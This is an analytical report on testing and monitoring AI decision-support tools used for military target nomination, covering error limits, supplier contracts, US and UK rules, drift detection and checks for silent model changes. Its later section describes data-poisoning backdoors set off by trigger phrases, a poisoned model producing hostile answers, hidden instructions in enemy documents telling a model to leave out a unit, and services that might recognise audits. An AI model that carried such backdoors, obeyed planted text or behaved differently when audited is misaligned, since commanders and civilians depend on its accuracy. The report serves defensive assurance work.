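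Enforcing such a limit takes staff time. Re-checking 3,000 buildings every four months requires about 25 checks a day. A cell that cannot manage this could apply the strict limit only to sites near homes, schools and hospitals, and remove other old entries from the target list until someone has time to check them.

The maximum error rate depends on how many mistakes the analysts catch. Suppose the commander wants no more than one wrong nomination to get past them for every 100 the system makes. If they catch four out of five wrong nominations, the system may get 5 in 100 wrong. If they catch only half because the pace is faster, the limit falls to 2 in 100. This limit is for judging the system. It does not permit anyone to approve a doubtful target, because the law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify each one. The cell should also set a separate, stricter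 limit for schools, hospitals and other protected sites, because an overall average would hide errors there.

Some faults arise in the exchange between staff and software. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose drawing a decision as a diagram and marking each point where a person and an AI system pass information to each other. At each point, the analyst asks how accurate the output is, whether its errors follow a pattern, whether its uncertainty is shown and whether a small change in the input changes the output greatly. The analyst then traces each possible fault back to its causes and forward to its effects. In their example, an imaginary AI adviser recommends landing sequences that air traffic controllers cannot understand in time, partly because small changes in the data keep altering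 the sequence. The controllers may start to ignore the adviser, or follow it without understanding it. The cell could react the same way to a target list that reshuffles whenever an aircraft's fuel figure changes.

### Dependencies that are easy to miss

Two tools from different companies may run on the same model. Suppose one tool assesses whether a site is military and another reviews the assessment, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about a site 1 per cent of the time. If they share a model, that figure could approach 10 per cent, and staff would be mistaken to treat the second tool's agreement as independent confirmation.

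A command may depend on fewer AI models than it has supplier contracts. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) reports that Britain has 26 suppliers under contract to provide AI decision support to the army's ASGARD programme, but they could all rely on the same few models. A planner can ask each supplier which model it uses, then block that model on a test network and see what stops working.

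The map should also show missing connections, because at Minab the analyst's warning was in a tool with no link to the official target database.

People may also remember an old system as a fallback after it has gone. Shelby describes a bank that replaces its rule-based payment monitoring with a machine-learning model. Once the bank has dismantled the old rules, the model is irreducible. Maven has replaced several older military systems, and for each one a planner should record whether the software still runs, whether it still receives current data and who can operate it. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that in March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a "program of record", a status that brings stable funding. This should make Maven more dependable, but the systems it replaced will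 still decay unless someone pays to maintain them.

### What the supplier contract must secure

Shelby concedes that a bank will struggle to monitor a model it uses through an outside company's interface, because the company may change the model's version without notice. A headquarters has the same problem, and its contract with the supplier should secure four things.

The supplier should give notice before it changes the model, the standing instructions that shape its answers, or the filters on its output. Any of these changes can alter a target assessment, so a promise to announce only "new models" is too narrow. The notice has to reach the headquarters that uses the system as well as the office that bought it, early enough for the staff to run their tests.

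The command also needs the right to stay on a fixed version. It can then compare the old and new versions on the same cases, and go back to the old one if the new one is worse. But the supplier has to keep an old model running, and the command may go without security repairs, so the contract should allow urgent repairs with immediate notice.

Logs should show the input, the output, the model version, the records used and their dates, and who accepted the result. The command should keep the logs itself, because it may need them after a dispute with the supplier. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also require suppliers to provide faithful, readable records of a model's reasoning and to declare where they cannot explain it.

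Finally, the command needs the right to test the version it uses, on its own network and with its own cases. It should be free to keep those cases secret, since a supplier that knows them could tune the model to pass.

### What current rules require

The Pentagon's AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, mostly concerns speed. It tells the Pentagon's digital and AI office to arrange with suppliers to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. It orders officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and creates a board that can waive non-statutory requirements. The strategy does help with substitutability, because it orders program managers to insist on open interfaces that let another company replace a component. But it does not specify how much error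 is acceptable. It also subjects exercises that do not meaningfully include AI to a funding review, which could discourage commands from rehearsing without AI.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, comes closer to the supplier terms that a headquarters needs. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade a system on which US forces depend, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. This meets part of the need for notice, but the memorandum does not define a material change or require that the headquarters using the system be told of one. It also does not mention fixed versions, logs or a command's right to test. It defines "AI incident response" to include recovery from unintentional loss of performance, but the term appears nowhere else in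 its public text.

Kane and Chaudhry are only partly right to object that NSPM-11 names no office responsible for assurance and directs no funding to it. The memorandum gives the defence secretary and intelligence chiefs 120 days to submit standard testing methods and a joint assurance strategy, but it does not say who must test a particular system before a headquarters uses it.

The U.S. Congress has ordered such assessments, though on a slower timetable. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the annual defence policy act, required the Pentagon to set up an assessment team by 1 June 2026. The team has until 1 June 2027 to finish a framework with performance standards and test procedures, and the Pentagon must assess all major AI systems by 1 January 2028. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year and meets other conditions, such as that compromising it would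 do serious harm. Maven easily has enough users, but a specialised tool used only by a 20-person cell does not. If a supplier releases a new model every month, about seven will appear between the framework and assessment deadlines. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore want the Pentagon to fund more testing before the framework is ready.

The strictest American testing rules do not apply to decision support. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires the armed services to monitor for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for new tests. It also requires data sources that the relevant staff can audit. But it covers only weapon systems, so these requirements could apply to a vision model in a missile but not to the same model when it supplies a target list.

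That may change. NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should treat software that selects targets as part of a weapon system in its own right. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to software used for operational planning, target development and engagement recommendations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The committee's draft *FY27 NDAA CITI Print* also includes a programme for reporting AI incidents.

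The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is broader than the American rules because it governs the ministry's development and use of AI whether or not a system is a weapon. According to *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the ministry must monitor performance continuously and ensure that suppliers can show where their data came from. These duties fit a headquarters better than the American rules do, but they may be hard to carry out. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of applying the directive.

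### Fast adoption or more testing

According to the American strategy, military AI is a race, and the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. Delay does have drawbacks. If an old model gets 8 nominations in 100 wrong and a new one gets 5 wrong, a cell that makes 100 nominations a day will produce 90 extra wrong ones during a 30-day wait. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper as saying that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight by Congress but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the hard part would be loosening restrictions promptly as the technology improves.

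The calculation above uses the new model's error rate on the cell's own work, which someone has to find by testing. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. The benchmark is weak evidence of how often today's models are wrong, but the wide range shows why a general reputation for quality is a poor substitute for a local test. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that haste can be self-defeating, because operators who do not know how a model fails learn to distrust it and work around it.

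The two aims conflict less than they seem to. The 30-day target requires the Pentagon to be able to deploy a new model quickly, but it does not require every cell to drop its old one on the same day. The strategy's criticism of models that are "months or years old" does rule out staying on a fixed version indefinitely. A command could let its staff use a new model for Tier 4 work as soon as the model arrives. The target-nomination cell could run it alongside the old version and switch once tests show it stays within the cell's error limit.

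## Measuring whether the system still performs as it did

The target-nomination cell will tolerate at most 5 wrong nominations in 100 from its AI. To know whether the system stays within that limit, the cell has to keep checking nominations after the system enters service. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 testing practices and found that established methods depend on the assumption that a system stays as it was tested until someone formally changes it. This assumption is weak for AI agents. An officer coming on watch may inherit an agent's notes from earlier watches, and those notes can change how the agent behaves even if its software version stays the same. Some evidence of the system's performance therefore has to come from its use in service. Richard and colleagues also propose setting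 conditions under which older test results expire.

The most direct check is to compare the system's answers with ground truth. Changes in its inputs or behaviour are easier to observe but are weaker evidence of whether the answers are right.

### Why ground truth is scarce in war

A full damage assessment may be long delayed, as the Minab case showed, and it covers only the places that forces attacked. If the system nominates an empty warehouse and the commander rejects it for lack of aircraft, probably nobody will ever look inside.

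Objects the system missed are even harder to count, because they don't appear on any list. If one video clip in 500 shows a launcher, analysts have to watch about 25,000 randomly chosen clips to see 50 launchers.

The cell should randomly choose which answers to check. Analysts tend to re-examine the nominations they doubt, which makes the system look worse than it is. Checking only approved strikes makes it look better than it is, because the staff have already removed the nominations that seemed wrong.

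The cell already has to re-check about 25 listed buildings a day to keep its records current. If it notes what the system concluded about each building before each check, it can use the same checks to measure the system's accuracy.

A second AI model could assess the first one's work, but it would need testing too. Richard and colleagues cite a benchmark in which none of the AI models judging agents' work did well on every type of task. In another experiment, researchers altered an agent's written reasoning but left its actions unchanged, and the judges' false-positive rates rose by up to 90 per cent. AI judges are therefore better suited to picking out cases for a person to examine than to certifying a system.

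### Known-answer tests

Known-answer tests help overcome this shortage. The cell can film its own vehicles at recorded positions, or reuse old pictures of sites that troops have since visited, and send these items through the same software as its live requests. This tests the system, whereas planting errors to see whether the staff catch them tests the staff.

Known-answer tests cover only the cases in the test set. A set built in summer does not test the model on snow, and a model can still score well on pictures of the old convoys after the enemy has moved its launchers into civilian lorries.

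The number of items needed depends on the size of the fall in accuracy. Suppose long experience shows that the system gets 95 per cent of items right. The cell accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall. If *p*₀ is the normal accuracy and *p*₁ the reduced accuracy, the usual approximation for the number of items is:

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

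The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for the 5 per cent and the 80 per cent. For a fall to 85 per cent, the formula gives ((0.359 + 0.301) ÷ 0.10)², or about 44 items. An exact calculation gives 52, because staff can only count whole errors, but the approximation is good enough for planning.

| Accuracy falls from 95 per cent to | Items needed | Days at ten items a day | Extra wrong nominations by then |
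|---|---|---|---|
| 85 per cent | 44 | 4.4 | 44 |
| 90 per cent | 150 | 15 | 75 |
| 92 per cent | 383 | 38.3 | 115 |

The last column is for a cell that makes 100 nominations a day. The cell would detect the large fall on the fifth day but would need more than five weeks to detect the small one. Halving the size of a fall roughly quadruples the number of items needed to detect it, so the small fall does more damage before anyone notices it.

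A delay in detecting a drop in accuracy does more harm when the system nominates more targets. According to GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterwards, and the journalist Katrina Manson warns that the ability to cross-check them is eroding. Ten random checks a day measure accuracy about as well for 5,000 daily targets as for 100. But at the same error rate, a system that handles 5,000 makes fifty times as many mistakes while staff collect enough checks to detect the drop.

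### A control chart for daily results

The formula assumes that the cell collects all its items and then tests once. If the cell tests every day and reacts to the first bad result, a false alarm becomes more likely because each test adds another chance of one. Control charts are designed for repeated checking. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is suited to detecting small, lasting changes because it accumulates evidence from day to day.

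The cell runs ten known-answer items a day. At 95 per cent accuracy it should see 0.5 errors a day on average, and at 85 per cent it should see 1.5. Each day it adds the number of errors to a running score and subtracts 1, the midpoint between those two averages. The score never goes below zero, and the chart raises an alarm when it reaches 4. In this invented example, accuracy falls to 85 per cent from day 6:

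| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in ten | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The two errors on day 4 have no lasting effect, because the score returns to zero the next day. After day 6, errors raise the score faster than the daily subtraction lowers it. Only day 10 looks unusual on its own, and even a healthy system has a day that bad about once every three months.

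If errors are independent, this chart gives a false alarm about once in 900 days and detects a fall to 85 per cent in about 8 days on average. Setting the alarm at 3 shortens the average detection time to about 6 days but gives a false alarm about every 225 days. The original chart takes about 66 days to detect a fall to 92 per cent, because the average of 0.8 errors a day is less than the 1 subtracted. A cell that worries about small falls needs to subtract less or test more items.

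An alarm is a reason to investigate, but whether to stop using the system is a separate decision. If the system was already degraded when the cell measured its normal accuracy, the chart will show that degraded level as normal.

### Faults that affect few requests

Some faults affect only a few requests. If a fault affects 1 per cent of requests, the chance that *n* tests all miss it is 0.99^*n*. Getting that chance below 5 per cent takes 299 tests, or 30 days at ten tests a day. Even if a test triggers the fault, the staff may not recognise it, because a system with 95 per cent accuracy makes about 15 ordinary errors in 299 tests.

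Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that year in the computers and software that ran its Claude models. The models kept answering requests, but some of the answers were worse.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers made the fault more common. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the fault from 5 August to 4 September.

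The second fault started on 25 August and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. It affected Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The third came from a hidden error in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. This error could make a model drop the most likely next word, and it affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, according to InfoQ. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

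While the first fault affected 0.8 per cent of requests, an outside tester would have needed about 373 requests for a 95 per cent chance of encountering it at least once. Only 18 requests would have been enough at 16 per cent. The requests had to come from separate conversations, because once a conversation reached a wrong server, its later messages usually went there too, which also concentrated the harm in those conversations. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server.

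Anthropic's own tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final score could look normal. The three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different machines, which made users' complaints seem contradictory. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic's privacy practices made the investigation particularly difficult because they limited engineers' access to users' conversations. Secrecy would probably create a similar obstacle on a classified network, where a supplier's engineers may be unable to read the requests, and the command would then have to find the fault itself.

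A model's performance can also depend on where it runs. On Amazon's cloud service, the first fault affected at most 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. A headquarters should therefore test the copy it uses, since good results from the supplier's public service may not apply to that copy.

Anthropic responded by making its tests more sensitive and running them continuously on its live systems, but a similar problem arose in 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much the model reasoned by default so that it would respond faster. A change on 26 March was meant to clear old reasoning once from conversations that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the reasoning was cleared again at every later turn, and the model kept working but increasingly lost track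 of why it had made earlier choices. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short.

Anthropic had tested that instruction for several weeks and found no decline. One test in a later, broader set showed a 3 per cent drop, and it withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Customers who connected their own programs directly to the model were unaffected, so tests that bypassed Claude Code would have found nothing wrong. Known-answer items should therefore go through the same application the staff use.

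### How an average hides a local failure

The published accuracy figures for Maven are old and describe earlier models, but they show why test conditions matter. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that about a week after its first combat trials began, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. Figures published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at about 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. The two Maven figures come from different tests, so they do not show that its accuracy declined.

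Maven's training data contained mostly desert scenes, and its success rate dropped in other surroundings. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's 2026 book on Maven, reports that the algorithms performed poorly in Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Training a single algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, so it was hard to adapt them quickly to an unfamiliar landscape.

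Suppose that 90 of the cell's 100 daily nominations come from desert and 10 from snow-covered mountains. If accuracy stays at 95 per cent in the desert but falls from 95 to 45 per cent in the snow, overall accuracy falls only to 90 per cent. At ten random checks a day, the cell would need 15 days, or 150 items, to detect that drop. If the cell scores the snow items separately, five are enough. A system that is still 95 per cent accurate on snow items gets two or more of five wrong only about 2 per cent of the time, while one that is 45 per cent accurate does so about 87 per cent of the time. The ten daily checks include one snow item on average, so the cell would have its five in about five days.

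The cell should choose a few groups of results to test in advance, such as those from snow, a newly installed sensor and sites near schools, because testing more groups makes a false alarm more likely. If it tests 20 groups and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 per cent.

The analysts' accuracy of 84 per cent also matters because analysts often supply the answers against which a command scores its AI. If the question is yes-or-no, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher, and the analysts and the AI make independent errors, a fall in the AI's true accuracy from 95 to 85 per cent lowers its agreement with the analysts only from 80.6 to 73.8 per cent. Detecting that smaller fall takes about 226 items, compared with 44 if the answers are all correct. A small set of answers confirmed on the ground can therefore be more useful than a much larger set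 labelled from pictures.

### Checks that need no ground truth

The cell can monitor inputs from the first day, without knowing the correct answers. It records features such as terrain, weather, camera type and the age of database entries, and compares them with the data it used to test the system. If 2 per cent of the test pictures showed snow and 40 per cent of this week's do, the accuracy measured in testing is a poor guide to current accuracy.

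Input monitoring misses changes in what the inputs mean. If launchers start to travel in civilian lorries, the video still shows lorries on roads. Many input changes are also harmless, so an alarm from input monitoring is weaker evidence of trouble than a failed known-answer test.

Richard and colleagues argue that the staff should also monitor an agent's behaviour, such as which tools it uses and in what order. If an agent used to consult recent imagery before nine in ten nominations and now does so before only five in ten, something has changed, even if the final lists look normal. But an agent's behaviour also varies when nothing is wrong. Two staffs can give a planning system the same problem and receive different plans without either making a mistake.

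The cell therefore needs to measure normal variation first, because that variation can be larger than the effect people are looking for. It runs the same task repeatedly while keeping the model version, settings, tools and starting memory fixed, and records how much the results differ. Richard and colleagues cite a study of ten recent designs for coordinating agents. For seven of them, the reported effect was smaller than the ordinary difference between runs.

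Repeated runs of one item are also weaker evidence than the same number of different items. If the cell runs 20 items five times each, and results for the same item have a correlation of 0.5, its 100 results are equivalent to about 100 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 33, independent ones. Treating them as 100 would make the cell too sure of its accuracy figure. A more basic limit of repeated runs is that a system that gives the same wrong answer every time will appear perfectly stable.

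Once the cell knows the normal variation, it can use a frozen reference copy. Richard and colleagues describe this as a twin of the system as certified, with the same model, configuration and starting state. The cell periodically gives the twin a sample of live inputs and compares its answers with the live system's. The comparison works best if the cell also gives the twin recorded copies of the database replies and search results that the live system received. Otherwise their answers may differ only because the database changed in between.

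The agent that wrongly recorded a bridge as destroyed keeps routing convoys around it. Its twin, which lacks that record, sends them over the bridge. The difference gives the staff a specific bridge to check, although it does not show which of the two is right.

This method can also work quickly, because nobody has to establish the right answers first. If two runs of a healthy system choose the same top target 90 per cent of the time, about 69 inputs are enough to detect a fall in agreement to 80 per cent, with the same error rates as before. The cell could run those in one day.

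New camouflage can cause the same errors in the fielded agent and its twin, so their outputs will still match when both are wrong. The fielded agent should also diverge from its twin as it learns facts about the war, which makes a growing difference harder to interpret over time. The cell can keep a twin only if its contract lets it retain the old version of the model.

### Testing whether the supplier has changed the model

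A headquarters may also want to check that the supplier still provides the model the headquarters tested. Asking the model its name is unreliable, and comparing two answers word for word fails because a language model's wording normally varies. Researchers instead compare many answers statistically.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed an early test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing*. An auditor sends about 25 prompts to the service and a trusted reference copy, and collects around ten answers to each prompt from both. The test counts how often pairs of answers have the same word or word fragment in the same position. If answers from different sources match less often than answers from the same source, the service probably differs from the reference copy. The test detected changes such as compression of the model with a median power of 77.4 per cent, meaning it caught a typical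 change about three times in four. In summer 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) later applied the test to companies that resell access to well-known models. It warns that passing does not guarantee the service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled questions. A supplier could also recognise an audit and treat it differently from normal use. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tried to prevent this by avoiding recognisable patterns of requests. Their test ranks each answer from the service among answers from a local copy of the authentic model. If the models are the same, every rank should be about equally common.

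A supplier may replace the model for only some requests, which is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores how surprising each answer would be if it came from the promised model. It first adjusts for legitimate differences in settings, which tend to shift all the answers together, and then counts the answers that are still unusually surprising. With 200 requests and a tenth of the answers coming from another model, it had at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of the 16 cases tested. In the paper's controlled comparison, adapted versions of the tests by Gao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues detected none of the main substitutions at that rate.

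Its results were uneven, however. In one setting that imitated ordinary use, it never detected that a tenth of the answers came from an older release of the same model. It also requires the model's weights, the numbers that define it, so the auditor can run a copy. These are available for openly published models, but a headquarters that uses a closed commercial model would usually need the supplier's help.

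Two methods by a French research group work without a copy of the model. The first, described in Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sends a single letter to the service and reads the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. The group checked 189 services every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. But only 23 per cent of the services the group could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned these probabilities.

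The second method needs only the text the model returns. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for short inputs to which the model has two almost equally likely first words. With its randomness set to the minimum, a model normally gives the same answer every time, but on these inputs it alternates between the two words. Even a tiny change in the model can make one of them stop appearing. The researchers sent a few such inputs a day to 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public change log confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider had redirected requests for one model to a different model. Hourly checks would have cost about 52 cents per service per year, which a headquarters could easily afford. The method fails on some services, including ones that hide the start of the model's reasoning.

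A supplier may sincerely report that nothing has changed. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a service's behaviour can shift while its provider still considers the model the same.

A detected change may be an improvement, a fault or a harmless change of hardware, so the cell should rerun its known-answer items after detecting one. It should also run them regularly even when no change test has raised an alarm, because accuracy can fall while the model stays the same.

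## Detecting deliberate compromise

Known-answer tests detect drift because it affects test items in much the same way as live ones. But an adversary can corrupt a model so that it still passes, because the cell's test items are unlikely to contain the word or marking that triggers the corrupted behaviour. The adversary can also interfere with very few cases, or wait for the night of an attack, when staff have the least time to check.

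Suppose the target-nomination cell makes 3,000 nominations a month and checks a random 300 of them. Drift that spoils 300 nominations will show up in about 30 of the checks. If an enemy corrupts only three, to draw strikes onto decoys, there is a 73 per cent chance that the checks will miss all three. Even if the checks include one, it will look like an ordinary mistake.

### How an adversary can interfere

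An attacker can poison training data by publishing text on the public web, where developers collect most of the text for language models. An attacker could also infiltrate the contractors who often sell developers the smaller set of examples for fine-tuning, the later stage that adapts the model. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, a behaviour that a hidden trigger sets off.

An enemy can also falsify the model's inputs without altering the model. It can use decoys against the sensors, forge reports that may deceive a language model as they would a person, or hide instructions in a document. A language model receives its user's request and the document it has to summarise as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in the document as part of the request. An enemy report might include a line, invisible on the printed page, that instructs the software to leave out a certain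 unit. An analyst who reads only the summary would have no reason to suspect the omission. AI agents add to this risk because they select sources while they work, as Richard and colleagues note, so nobody can inspect all the documents beforehand.

### How little poisoned data it takes

Researchers used to describe data poisoning by the share of the training data that an attacker controls. This made large models look safe, because most attackers could not plant even 0.1 per cent of an enormous dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

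The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of their training text.

Finding so few documents by reading samples would be very hard. If ordinary documents are as long as the poisoned ones, the largest dataset contains about 155 million documents. An inspector who read 100,000 of them at random would have a 15 per cent chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned ones.

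The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Whether the attack succeeded depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The poisoned model did about as well as an unpoisoned one on standard ability tests.

These results show that an attacker needs few documents, but not that anyone could plant a useful backdoor in a military system. Gibberish output is easy to notice. Commercial models also go through further training after learning from the web, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive that training. In a smaller experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German.

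Adding clean data can also strengthen a poisoning attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German words, and an ordinary copy of the model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

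Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always appear together, so training links German mainly to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German. This leaves the name as the feature that predicts it. They express the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, as:

*L* = 1 ÷ [1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀)]

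Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking German to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises it to 0.76. The formula fits the pattern but is only a hypothesis, and it does not explain why a very large amount of poison sometimes works by itself.

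The effect also appeared, though more weakly, for a more worrying behaviour. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating at tasks, each with an instruction that encouraged cheating. When they gave the model that instruction with unrelated questions, 6.7 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile. The figure rose to 15.7 per cent when four fifths of the training examples were clean. The experiments used small models and poisoned data that the researchers had made, but they are still a good reason to test a model trained on the final mixture of data, since a supplier that tests each batch separately could approve a harmful batch.

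### Why German inquiries kept clearing Enigma

There is a public record of armed forces investigating broken ciphers, but no comparable record for corrupted AI models. A broken cipher, like a compromised model, keeps working normally for its users. The German forces enciphered much of their radio traffic with the Enigma machine. From 1941 the Allies read many of the German navy's messages, although they could not read U-boat traffic for most of 1942.

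*Der Fall WICHER*, Meyer's declassified article for the US National Security Agency, describes an early warning to the Germans. After conquering Poland in 1939, they found deciphered German messages among Polish papers. The Polish officers they questioned over the following years were too senior to know how the messages had been deciphered. German specialists thought this would take a special machine or a very long punch-card operation, and doubted that the Poles had managed it. They corrected a weakness in the operating procedure, added more plug connections to the cipher machine's settings and dropped the matter.

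By early 1943 Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, was suspicious. His boats had searched the North Atlantic convoy routes for two and a half weeks in January and found nothing, according to an unsigned history on the website Weapons and Warfare. German codebreakers were also reading some Allied reports on U-boat positions, which could be worryingly accurate. One report from April placed 20 boats in an area that contained 18.

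Vice-Admiral Erhard Maertens, who had cleared Enigma in a 1941 inquiry, investigated it again and cleared it. Direction-finding, which locates a ship from its radio transmissions, was the source given in the Allied reports. Papers from a French Resistance radio station showed that agents were reporting when U-boats left port. Some of the Allied information was vague, and Maertens argued that deciphered messages would have made it exact. In February the Germans had also found a new type of radar in a crashed British bomber, and U-boats' warning receivers could not detect it.

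Further signs appeared that year. On 27 April the Allies reported five U-boats in a refuelling area. No boat there had used its radio for several days, so direction-finding could not easily explain the report. In early August the navy noticed that Allied forces had turned up at all its recent rendezvous at sea. The same month, an agent in Washington reported that the Americans were reading U-boat orders. Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007) says this warning led to little action. According to Meyer, the navy preferred to blame radar and treason.

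Radar, direction-finding and agents did help the Allies, so each incident had a believable innocent explanation. The mistake was to judge the incidents separately. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the enemy is reading the cipher, and each incident is three times as likely if the enemy is. One incident raises the chance to 14 per cent, and four raise it to 81 per cent. An investigator who explains each one away and starts again at 5 per cent will never get past 14 per cent. This calculation assumes that the incidents are independent, but a new radar could have caused several of them. The most valuable evidence was therefore what radar could not explain, such as the agent's report.

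The evidence was also scattered. Meyer found that the navy apparently did not know about the Polish decrypts, and the armed forces high command did not know about the agent's report. A 1940 order by Hitler had restricted who could know what. The investigators were judging their own work. *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a history by the US Navy's codebreaking organisation, OP-20-G, shows that one branch of the German navy was responsible for both the navy's ciphers and their security.

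Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* explains that the Allies exploited weaknesses in the Enigma machine and in the language of its messages, because there were too many possible settings to try them all. In 1944 the German navy finally told a young lieutenant named Frowein to study the machine's security. Within months he showed that an attacker who could guess 50 letters of a message could recover the settings. His study tested Enigma more thoroughly than earlier attempts to explain away its apparent leaks.

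According to Meyer, the German air force's chief signals officer called Enigma only 50 per cent secure in late 1942 and banned sending operational orders by radio. By 1944 many German precautions looked as if the Germans knew that the Allies were reading Enigma. But they suspected stolen or betrayed settings, so they mostly added protection against theft. This evidence suggests that a Publishers Weekly review of *Delusions of Intelligence* is too simple in blaming the German failure on a refusal to consider that anyone could solve Enigma.

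### How the Allies proved that Naval Cypher No. 3 was broken

Britain and the United States made a similar mistake with Naval Cypher No. 3, which they used to direct Atlantic convoys. The Naval Historical Society of Australia reports that German codebreakers read it throughout 1942, including 80 per cent of the messages by December. Accounts differ on when Britain found out. The Independent's *Revealed* says the Germans broke the cipher in March 1942 and the breach went undiscovered for five months. According to Weapons and Warfare, the British learned of it in December from deciphered Enigma messages. The British added precautions that month, but by February 1943 the Germans had found a way around them.

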